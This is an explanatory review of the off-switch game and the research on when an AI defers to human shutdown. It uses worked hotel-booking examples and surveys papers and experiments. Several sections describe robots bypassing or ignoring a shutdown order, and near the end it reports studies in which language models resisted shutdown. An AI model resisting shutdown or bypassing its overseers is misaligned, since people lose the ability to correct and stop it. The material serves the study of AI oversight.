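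A human can err by refusing good actions or by allowing bad ones, and these mistakes affect the robot's choice differently. Wängberg and colleagues treat them separately and let the robot's belief about U be any probability distribution. They represent a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, so that she picks the worse option on purpose. Nature decides whether U is negative and whether the human's utility function is reversed. The robot can't tell the four resulting situations apart.

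Its choice then depends on five quantities: the probability that U is zero or more, the average of U when it is, the average of U when it is negative, and the probabilities that the human answers correctly in each of those two cases. Call the last two r₊ and r₋. The first three determine G and L, so the expected utilities are

Act: G − L

Switch itself off: 0

Defer: r₊ × G − (1 − r₋) × L

Subtracting one line from another gives both comparisons:

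- Acting is better than deferring if (1 − r₊) × G is greater than r₋ × L. The good actions that the human would wrongly refuse then outweigh the bad ones she would rightly stop.
- Switching off is better than deferring if (1 − r₋) × L is greater than r₊ × G. The bad actions that she would wrongly allow then outweigh the good ones she would rightly allow.

These conditions differ from the ones Wängberg and colleagues print. Their main theorem has r₋ where the value of deferring needs 1 − r₋, although their proof has the right term. The corollary that compares acting with deferring also leaves out the value of the good actions. As printed, its condition requires a positive sum of two terms, neither of which can be positive, so no robot would ever bypass a human.

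Under the corrected conditions, an optimistic robot is more willing to defer to a careless human than to an overcautious one. In the original hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8. Suppose Harriet approves every good booking but stops only a tenth of the bad ones. Deferring is worth 18 − 0.9 × 8 = 10.8, against 10 for booking outright, so the robot asks. If she instead stops every bad booking but also refuses half of the good ones, deferring is worth only 9, and the robot books without asking. A pessimistic robot is more willing to defer to an overcautious human, and may give up on the hotel without asking if Harriet approves too many bad bookings.

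The five quantities are enough only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the size of U, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as enough for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Suppose good bookings are equally likely to be worth +2 or +98, and Harriet is right about the first kind half the time and about the second kind always. She is right about 75 percent of good bookings, and their average value is 50, so calculating from the five quantities gives her approvals a value of 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 per good booking. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 98 = 49.5. The conditions apply to a noisily rational human only if r₊ and r₋ weight each answer by the size of U, which would make r₊ 0.99 in this example.

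### Four cases

Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who deliberately minimizes her own utility is a counterintuitive picture of irrationality, and that the robot in that model never learns anything about her preferences. In their version, it learns them from the human's noisy choices between pairs of options before it decides whether to defer. They sort the results into four cases:

| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
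|---|---|---|
| **Rational human** | Neither other move is better than deferring | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Human who errs** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least that of both other moves |

The top row matches the theorem for a rational human. The bottom left cell is a version of Corollary 1 for options with unequal utilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that this result would still hold if the robot were certain but wrong. So if the human might err, a robot that defers must be uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference, since the robot with a mean of 10 and a σ of 10 bypassed a human whose noise was also 10.

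In each of 1,000 simulations testing the bottom row, a simulated human made 30 noisy choices, and four versions of the robot estimated her utility from them. One version kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. The other three kept a probability distribution over her possible utilities, calculated with different degrees of accuracy, and they all sometimes deferred. These three differed much less from one another than from the first.

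A second kind of imperfect human changes the bottom left cell. She makes no random mistakes, but she can't tell two options apart when their utilities are too close, so she accepts either. Benavoli and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the payoff in those cases. For a robot that is certain of her utility, deferring is a bad choice only when the options are too close for her to distinguish. Otherwise she always answers correctly, and deferring ties with the robot's best alternative.

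## Choosing how uncertain the robot should be

A robot that is certain of U never gains by deferring to a human who might err, and a wider belief usually gives it more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that complete uncertainty would give the largest margin of safety, but that a robot with no idea of what people want cannot do anything useful for them. They therefore also ask how much uncertainty the designer should build in.

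### The designer and the unknown customer

The designer is programming a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows, perhaps from market research, how U varies across customers, and she expects each customer to give the robot a noisy estimate of their own U. Both the variation and the noise are Gaussian. The correct belief about a customer's U combines that customer's estimate with the distribution across customers, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

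For example, suppose a hotel's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 across customers, and the noise in a customer's estimate also has a standard deviation of 20. Harriet estimates the value at 40. Because the prior and her estimate are equally precise, the robot's belief should have a mean of 25, halfway between 10 and 40, and a standard deviation of 14.1. If Harriet never makes mistakes when she answers, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.2.

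The designer can raise Δ by programming the robot to assume customers' estimates are noisier than they are. If the robot assumes noise of 60 instead of 20, its belief widens to a standard deviation of 19, and its mean drops to 13 because it gives Harriet's estimate less weight. Δ rises to 2.8. But the robot then responds less to what this particular customer wants. If it ignored her estimate, it would treat her as an average customer.

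Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this kind of change and plotted the results in three panels:

- The average value of the game to customers is highest when the robot's standard deviation equals that of the correct belief.
- Δ keeps rising as the standard deviation grows beyond that point.
- When the robot has more actions to choose from, reaching a given Δ takes away more of the value.

The paper does not give the parameter values, such as the amount of noise, or specify whether the simulated customers made mistakes when they answered, so the size of the losses is hard to interpret. The position of the peak does not depend on these details, because a robot with the correct belief picks the move with the highest average payoff for customers like the one in front of it. A robot with any other belief can at best match that average payoff.

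The robot's value falls only when the designer makes it less certain than its information justifies. A robot with the correct belief may already have a good reason to defer, so the simulation does not show that every incentive to defer reduces value. But "The Off-Switch Game" takes the simulation as evidence that building systems that people can turn off is likely to reduce the systems' value.

### When extra doubt costs nothing

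The original game has one possible action, no penalty for asking, and a human who never makes mistakes. Under these conditions, making the robot more uncertain does no harm, because deferring already achieves the best possible payoff.

Suppose the robot's true information puts the booking's value between +10 and +70. If the designer widens the robot's belief to run from −60 to +140, the robot strictly prefers asking Harriet to booking directly, instead of being indifferent. Harriet says yes to every booking, so the average payoff is 40 whether or not the robot asks.

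The losses in the simulation must therefore come from something the basic game leaves out. One candidate, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, is that a very uncertain robot cannot pick the right action to propose. The other is human error.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whatever the value of U. If the robot's information shows that a booking is worth between −10 and +90, acting is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.1 × 41 = 36.4, so the robot should book without asking. A designer who wants more deference makes the robot believe that the range is −110 to +190, which has the same mean. The robot now expects 52.1 from deferring, so it asks, and Harriet ends up 3.6 worse off on average than if it had booked without asking.

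Too little doubt causes the opposite error. If the true range is −40 to +60, deferring is worth 18 − 0.1 × 26 = 15.4 and acting is worth 10. A robot that is sure the booking is worth between +5 and +15 sees no bad outcome for Harriet to prevent, so it books without asking. On average, this leaves her 5.4 worse off than if it had deferred.

An incorrect spread matters only if it changes the robot's move. For evenly spread beliefs and a 10 percent error rate, the robot defers when half the width of its range is at least twice its mean, or equivalently, when it sees at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong if it decides alone. With a mean of 40, it starts deferring when the range reaches −40 to +120. A designer could widen the first robot's belief to just short of that range without changing what the robot does.

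A real designer has to choose one setting for many customers. Suppose the mean of the robot's belief varies evenly between −50 and +50 across customers, and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within 50 of that mean. The designer chooses the half-width of the range that the robot assumes around the mean. Customers still answer wrongly 10 percent of the time.

| Half-width the robot assumes | Customers it asks | Average payoff | Average Δ, as the robot calculates it |
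|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 20 | those with a mean between −10 and +10 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| 50 (correct) | those with a mean between −25 and +25 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | all | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| 200 | all | 13.3 | 28.3 |

The payoff peaks at the correct half-width and Δ keeps rising beyond it, as in the paper's simulation. With an assumed half-width of 20, the robot decides alone for some customers whose answers would have helped. With 100, it asks customers about bookings where their mistakes do more harm than its own would. The last two rows have the same payoff because the robot asks everyone in both. If the customers never made mistakes, asking all of them would be worth 16.7 on average, and making the robot more uncertain would not lower that.

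A robot can lose much more by acting when it should have asked than by asking when it should have acted. Asking unnecessarily loses at most what the human's mistakes take away, which is the error rate times the average size of U, or 4.1 in the example with the range from −10 to +90. Acting wrongly can lose almost all of the expected loss from bad actions, which the error rate does not limit. Suppose a booking has a 99 percent chance of being worth +50 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −10,000, and the robot has wrongly ruled out the bad case. It books, and the true average payoff is −50.5. Asking Harriet, with her 10 percent error rate, would have had an average payoff of 34.6.

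So if the designer has only one action to worry about and doesn't know how wide the robot's belief should be, she has good reason to err on the wide side.

### When the robot has to choose what to propose

A robot with several possible actions needs information to decide which one to propose to the human. Suppose one hotel is worth +30 to Harriet and another −20, and the robot does not know which is which. It has a clue, perhaps an old review she wrote, that points to the right hotel 80 percent of the time. The robot can propose only one hotel, and Harriet never makes mistakes.

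If the robot follows the clue, it proposes the good hotel with probability 0.8, and Harriet refuses the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 30 = 24. A robot that doubts the clue so much that it picks at random gets 0.5 × 30 = 15. Its Δ is 10, against 4 for the robot that trusts the clue the right amount. The more deferential robot is less useful because it proposes the bad hotel more often, and Harriet can refuse that hotel but can't tell the robot to offer the other one.

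In this example, a little extra doubt would have been harmless. A robot that thinks the clue is right only 60 percent of the time still proposes the hotel it points to, so it still gets 24 and its Δ is 8. Doubt becomes harmful when the robot has other information that the clue has to outweigh. Suppose that 60 percent of past customers preferred the first hotel. The robot should still follow the clue when it points to the second one. But if the designer makes the robot think the clue is right only 55 percent of the time, the robot will propose the first hotel to everybody, which is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Telling a robot that customers' own estimates are unreliable, as the designer does in the paper, carries this risk.

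Ignoring the clue loses more value when there are more options. If one hotel out of five is worth +30 and the rest are worth −20, a random proposal is worth 6. With ten hotels, it is worth 3. Following a clue that still finds the good hotel 80 percent of the time is worth 24 in both cases, so the loss grows from 9 with two hotels to 18 with five and 21 with ten. This fits the steeper losses that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. They infer from those losses that it's harder to give an AI an incentive to accept oversight when its decisions are more complex.

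Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty can also make it propose long shots. When the robot plans to ask a human who never errs, it expects her to reject any bad proposal, so a wider belief makes a proposal look better. Suppose one hotel is certain to be worth 12 to Harriet, and another is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to +10. Proposing the second is worth 2.5 on average. If the designer makes the robot believe the range is −50 to +50, proposing it appears to be worth 12.5, and the robot offers it instead of the reliable hotel.

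How the robot estimates preferences also affects whether doubt changes its choice. Milli and colleagues compare two methods for a robot that learns from a human's noisy orders. One picks the preferences that would make her orders most probable, and the other averages over all the preferences the robot considers possible, taking its earlier beliefs into account. If the designer overstates how noisy the human is, the first method multiplies all the estimated preferences by the same factor, which keeps their order the same, so the robot's actions don't change. The averaging robot gives more weight to its earlier beliefs and may act differently. Averaging works better when the robot's assumptions are right, but it is more sensitive to mistakes in them.

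### A robot that keeps only its best estimate

The first row of the customer table describes a robot with no doubt, which keeps only the mean of its belief. Benavoli and colleagues included a robot of this kind among the four they simulated. It kept only its best estimate of the human's utility and never deferred in 1,000 runs.

The other three robots kept track of their uncertainty. Two approximated it with bell curves, and the third sampled from the full, lopsided distribution, which takes the most computation. The third robot's decisions were closest to ideal, but the differences among the three were small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that approximating uncertainty is better than ignoring it.

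Benavoli and colleagues report how often each robot deferred but not how much utility the human received, so the simulation cannot show how much value a robot loses by discarding its uncertainty. The robots also started by assuming the same kind of smooth random curve that generated the human's tastes, so their uncertainty was reasonably well founded. The designer of a real system may not know what kind of curve to assume.

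### What the follow-up adds

In their December 2025 follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues repeat the simulation and use it to answer a criticism of the approach, that calculating the robot's belief exactly can be impractically slow. They reply that approximate calculations are enough to make the robot defer sometimes.

They also add the step that the original game leaves out, in which the robot chooses what to propose. They consider three strategies:

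- The "natural" strategy maximizes the expected value of the better option, whether that is the proposal or the status quo.
- The "corporate" strategy maximizes the chance that the human says yes. They give it this name because a company that charges by use profits from many small exchanges.
- The "collaborative" strategy maximizes what the human will actually get, allowing for her mistakes.

If one hotel is certain to be worth +5 and another is equally likely to be worth +60 or −60, a natural robot proposes the second. That proposal is worth 30 on average if Harriet never errs, because she refuses the hotel when it is worth −60. A corporate robot proposes the first because she is sure to accept it. Both robots leave her in control of the switch, so her power to refuse does not alone guarantee that the robot offers her anything good.

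An uncertain robot generally needs several rounds to find the best proposal under any of these strategies, with the human stating new preferences each time. Repetition would reduce the loss in the two-hotel example, since the robot could offer the second hotel if the human rejected the first. It would also make the robot less uncertain, which would give it less reason to keep asking.

The follow-up also describes how designers can mislead the robot about the human. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that neither is better. Suppose Harriet cares about both price and quiet, and has no fixed way to trade one against the other. If she has to choose between a cheap, noisy hotel and an expensive, quiet one, she may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under a model of such wavering, a rational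 person looks to the robot like someone who makes mistakes. A robot that is also certain of her preferences will then bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one.

### Caution without exaggerated doubt

Designers can make a robot more cautious without permanently distorting its belief. Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey outright with some probability and otherwise follow its own estimate. If that probability shrinks to zero over time, the robot is most obedient when it knows least, and in the long run it still gains as much from its own judgment as it would have without this rule.

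Benavoli and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether designers could use what they know about people to give the robot starting beliefs that favor deferring, especially where the stakes are high. If these beliefs are more uncertain than the evidence supports, they have the same drawback as exaggerated noise, although the loss may be acceptable when a single bad action could be ruinous.

In their follow-up, they propose a ranked utility for the shutdown command instead of relying on the robot's uncertainty. Complying with the command always comes first, and the robot compares actions by their usefulness only when they comply equally well. No task benefit, however large, can then outweigh an instruction to stop. The robot's uncertainty still determines when it asks about ordinary decisions.

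*The Oversight Game* (2025) also does without built-in uncertainty about the human's reward. At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks for oversight, and it learns from rewards when to do which. The off-switch game is a special case with a single step, where oversight can only approve the action or turn the AI off. The AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe, so the human gets fewer unnecessary questions. The designer has to choose the right rewards instead of how uncertain the AI should be. If the rewards make asking too unattractive, the AI will learn to act alone when it should have asked.

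## Checking whether the result applies to a given system

Suppose a company says that its household robot will always accept shutdown because it is unsure what its owner wants. Uncertainty is only one condition of the theorem. The owner must also judge the robot's proposals reliably, and the robot must not have wrongly ruled out every bad outcome. Seven further questions determine whether the company can rely on the result:

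- Does the robot gain only what the human gains?
- Is asking free?
- Is there only one decision to make?
- Does the human know everything relevant that the robot knows?
- Is her answer the robot's only way to find out what the action is worth?
- Does the robot maximize expected utility, and is it certain that it will learn by Bayes' rule?
- Does the system choose its actions by their expected value to the human at all?

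### The robot gains only what the human gains

In the game, both players receive the same payoff, U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the economics of employment, where a company sets wages so that its employees act in its interest. Employees have their own interests, but an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with the person it serves. A conflict arises only because nobody can write a reward function that is right in every situation.

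Suppose the robot again receives a commission on top of U, this time of k for every completed booking, whether or not Harriet approved it. In the original hotel example, booking without asking is worth 10 + k to the robot. The robot expects Harriet to say yes with probability 0.6, so asking is worth 18 + 0.6k. Booking without asking is therefore better for the robot when k is more than 20.

That threshold is the average loss to Harriet from the bookings she would refuse. If the robot asks her, it gives up its commission only on those bookings, so it bypasses her when the commission is larger than the average harm it expects them to do. If its belief runs from −10 to +90, the average loss is only 5, so a commission of 6 is enough to make it bypass her, even though it is as uncertain about her tastes as before.

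The robot's payoffs can differ from the human's by accident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies robots whose programmers made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe route, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 depending on her preferences. The two cases are equally likely, and only she knows which is true. With probability 0.1, the programmers made a sign error and the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. Otherwise, the reward function is correct.

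The faulty robot is uncertain about her preferences, but it takes the risky route whatever she says because it scores that route as either 2 or 54. She loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so no instructions she could give would bring the average above zero. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to respect it, because the faulty robot still sees more to gain from carrying on.

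Carey grants that the theorem holds if the robot's prior and reward function contain no errors. But people want a shutdown button for cases where something else has gone wrong, so Carey would rather rely on a weaker assumption, such as that one small module correctly forces the robot to obey a shutdown order. With such a module, the human can ask for the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. The module fails if the robot can avoid the places where she can give the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this problem, because a large reward makes correctly programmed robots shut down too.

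In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati give a different reply. The two payoffs need not be identical if they share a "potential", a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever only that player changes its policy. If asking is also burdensome in a way that the paper specifies, an AI that gains by acting more independently cannot harm the human by doing so. The robot with the commission does not meet these conditions, because when k is 25 it gains 2 by booking without asking and Harriet loses 8. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, so a company that relies on these conditions has to show that its system's actual payoffs meet them.

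### Asking is free

The robot asks only if asking lowers the payoff by less than Δ, the robot's incentive to defer. Δ was 8 in the original hotel example and 0.5 for the robot that is 90 percent sure Harriet will like the hotel.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that people need time and mental effort to evaluate a proposal, and that the robot has to wait while they do. If each question lowers Harriet's payoff by 1, the 90 percent confident robot never asks, however many hotels it books, even though each booking has a 10 percent chance of being bad for her.

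When Benavoli and colleagues let every message reduce the payoff, they include the list of preferences that the human sends at the start. She sends the list before the robot moves, so it reduces the payoff of all three moves equally and doesn't discourage deferring. Only the additional message that deferring requires can make the robot bypass her.

Freedman and Gleave's advice not to penalize the robot for communicating applies to penalties that a designer adds, for example through a bonus for finishing quickly. The robot should still take Harriet's time into account, because losing it is a real loss to her. Freedman and Gleave imagine an assistant that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

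They suggest that a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, and still shuts down when told to, may be "near-corrigible", and that this may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The arithmetic partly supports this. The robot that saw a 1 percent chance of a booking worth −1,000 had a Δ of 10, so it would still ask if asking reduced the payoff by 1. But it asks only because it has considered that rare outcome and estimated its size roughly correctly.

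### There is only one decision

In the original game, a robot that shuts down loses only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth +1. The robot does not know these values. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off.

In a one-round game, the robot would obey the order to shut down. With 99 rounds left, shutting down is worth 0, but the robot may gain as much as 99 if it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action, so it ignores the order. It correctly infers from the order that the first action is bad for the human, but the order gives it no information about the second.

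The fix is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human then says "off" only if the robot has nothing better to propose, so the robot has no reason to resist. Anyone checking a real system should therefore find out whether its users can distinguish "don't do that" from "stop altogether", and whether the system treats the two differently.

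This repair makes the human's task harder, because she now has to judge everything the robot might do later as well as its immediate action. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer and more complicated. They suggest that she approve only plans that require the robot to check with her before each small step. She can judge small steps accurately, but the number of questions grows with the length of the task, so a robot designed to save her time will have an incentive to skip some of them.

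### The human knows what the robot knows

Harriet knows the exact value of U in the original game. She may not if the robot has seen something that she hasn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant does not. The assistant writes a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. The user can't tell. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

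| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 knows that running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The assistant and user can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The plan is worth 7/4 overall, and no other plan is worth more. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is rational and both players have the same payoff.

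Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans if the assistant learns nothing relevant from its observations beyond what the user learns from hers, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the example, a user who also knew the type of code would allow only the two good combinations. Always asking would then be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, more than 7/4.

Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, letting the assistant send more messages, but not enough to share everything, makes it defer less. Giving the human more information can do the same. In a second example, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. One type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and the other is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the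 whole number, the best assistant runs the first type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The whole number lets the pair avoid just the combination worth −5, but only if the assistant asks about the second type of code and not the first.

The assistant's independence benefits the user in all these cases, because the best plan is by definition the one with the highest payoff for her. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, since a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They also expect the knowledge gap to be widest for the most capable systems, which may have more sensors and compute faster. The test for a real system is whether it can explain everything it knows to the person at the switch in a form she can use, and showing her a short summary does not establish that.

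### Her answer is the only source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say an important limitation of their model is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. As the diary example showed, a robot that could learn U for itself without losing any utility would do as well alone as by asking, so the slightest loss from asking would make finding out alone better. Human error also makes asking worse. In the original hotel example, if Harriet gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, asking is worth 18 − 0.01 × 26 = 17.74, against 18 for finding out alone.

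The other source does not have to be perfect. Suppose Harriet's past bookings correctly indicate whether she would be better off with this hotel 99 percent of the time, and her own answers are right 97 percent of the time. Following the records is worth 17.74, and following her answer is worth 17.22. If errors in the records and in her answers are independent, the robot has no use for her answer once it has read the records. When the records indicate that the hotel is good for her, letting her decide would avoid an expected loss of 0.08 from bad hotels but give up an expected gain of 0.53 from good ones. When they indicate that it is bad for her, the robot does better by dropping the hotel than by proposing it to her.

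This matters most for systems that learn a lot about the people they serve, such as an assistant that reads its user's mail, because they may defer at first and stop once they have learned enough. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the discussion below the post, Gleave wrote that this may be acceptable if the AI has learned the person's preferences perfectly, and that the danger is an AI that has become sure of something false. For example, an AI that is wrongly certain you love vanilla ice cream may attribute your request for chocolate to a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

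One possible remedy is to have the robot consider many models of the person, so that evidence against one of them can still count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that work well across a whole class of possible human policies. Neither proposal restores the guarantee, but both make the robot less likely to conclude wrongly that it has nothing more to learn from the person.

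### The robot maximizes expected utility and trusts its own learning

The link between deferring and the value of information depends on how the robot makes decisions. Good's theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, so that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it learns.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example without this certainty. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct guess wins her $1 and a wrong one loses her $2, so she expects to lose $0.50 on either bet and would decline. Someone offers to tell her the result of the first toss before she decides. The result is irrelevant to the second toss, but Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90 percent sure that the second toss will come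 out the other way, and bet on it. Learning the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse the offer, even if she would have reasoned perfectly.

Ann can also have reason to refuse relevant information. In Neth's second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and after one toss, the next has a ⅔ chance of landing the same way. A bet on the same result that wins or loses $1 is then worth ⅓. But Ann thinks she will overreact with probability ε and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −2. Learning the first result is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to hear it if ε is more than 1/7.

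A robot could have the same worry about how it will respond to Harriet's answer. If the robot whose belief runs from −10 to +90 makes the decision itself after hearing her answer, and thinks there is a probability δ that it will do the opposite of what she says, asking is worth 40.5 − 41δ. It should book without asking if δ is more than about 1.2 percent, the same threshold as for her own mistakes. Neth argues that advanced AI agents will have good reason for such doubts, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

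Other robots may not maximize expected utility. Neth's examples include agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and agents that follow the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version of Buchak's rule starts with the value of a gamble's worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

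Suppose such a robot thinks a hotel has a 40 percent chance of being worth +20 to Harriet and a 60 percent chance of being worth −30, and that she answers wrongly 10 percent of the time. If it asks, it has a 6 percent chance of −30, a 58 percent chance of 0 and a 36 percent chance of +20. The expected utility is 5.4, so a robot that maximizes expected utility asks. The risk-weighted value is

−30 + 30 × 0.94² + 20 × 0.36² = −0.9

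Switching off is worth 0, so the risk-averse robot shuts down without asking. This is safe but less useful, because Harriet never hears about a hotel she might have liked.

These cases matter for the original theorem only when Harriet might be wrong or when the robot hears her answer and then decides what to do about it. If she never makes mistakes and the switch itself carries out her answer, deferring is at least as good as both other moves whatever the value of U. A robot does not have to maximize expected utility to see that, and it does not have to trust its own learning, because it has no decision left to make after she answers. It is therefore important to know whether a system's stop command cuts the power or is a message that the system takes into account.

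One reply to Neth is that designers should not build agents with unusual decision rules. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their assistants to be too. Another reply is that a robot might refuse to defer only in very rare cases. Neth responds that a single case could do irreversible harm, and that nobody has given a good reason to think such cases would be rare.

### Strong assumptions and weak ones

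Neth draws a general dilemma from this for anyone trying to prove that an AI system will defer. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, can yield an interesting guarantee, but it may not apply to any system people build. Weak assumptions cover more systems, but little follows from them. Neth allows that some set of assumptions may be "just right" but doubts that anyone can identify it while we know so little about future AI agents.

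The hotel calculations suggest a partial solution, which is to ask how badly an assumption can fail before the robot stops deferring. The table gives the limits for two of the robots, assuming everything else is as in the original game.

| Departure from the game | Belief from −40 to +60 | Belief from −10 to +90 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on each booking | 20 | 5 |
| Loss from asking a question | 8 | 0.5 |
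| Harriet's error rate | 31% | 1.2% |

The limits do not hold when several assumptions fail together. With a commission of 10 and a loss of 5 for each question, both well within the first robot's limits, booking outright is worth 20 and asking is worth 18 + 6 − 5 = 19, so the robot books without asking her. A company would also have to know the robot's belief to calculate the limits. The limits replace a guarantee that holds only under perfect conditions with a margin that somebody could try to measure, but they do not remove Neth's dilemma.

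### Whether the system plays this game at all

All of these questions assume a system that has a probability distribution over U and picks the move it expects to be best for the human. Developers do not build today's language models that way. They first train a model to predict text. In a common next step, described by Benavoli and colleagues, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is usually an ordinary neural network that gives a single score, with no measure of uncertainty.

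The finished language model may still express doubt and ask questions, because people often prefer answers that do. But its training does not imply that it compares acting, deferring and switching off by their expected value to the user. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind these models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. A developer could build a larger system in which a separate program estimates U, tracks the uncertainty and decides when to ask. The theorem could apply to that program, provided the language model could not act without it.

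Experiments on how language models respond to shutdown requests therefore don't measure whether the result applies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models by inserting shutdown requests into records of software tasks. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model in a single setting was 11.7 percent. Some models carried on even after verifying that the request was genuine.

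Low rates like these do not confirm the theorem, since a model may comply only because its developers trained it to follow instructions. The failures do not refute it either, because the theorem applies only to systems that try to maximize the user's utility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 and 2 percent for two of the three, but only to 72 percent for the third. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how or why to shut down. The off-switch game has no variable for the clarity of a request, so it can't explain these changes.

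To show that a system defers for the reason given in the theorem, testers would have to change what it believes about U and about the person at the switch, and see whether its choices change accordingly. The robot in the game gains most from asking when it can't tell whether an action would be good or bad. It has no strict reason to wait for a switch it knows is random, and it bypasses a person it expects to be wrong too often. A system that stops at every request, including random ones, is easier to shut down than that robot, but not because it is uncertain about what people want.
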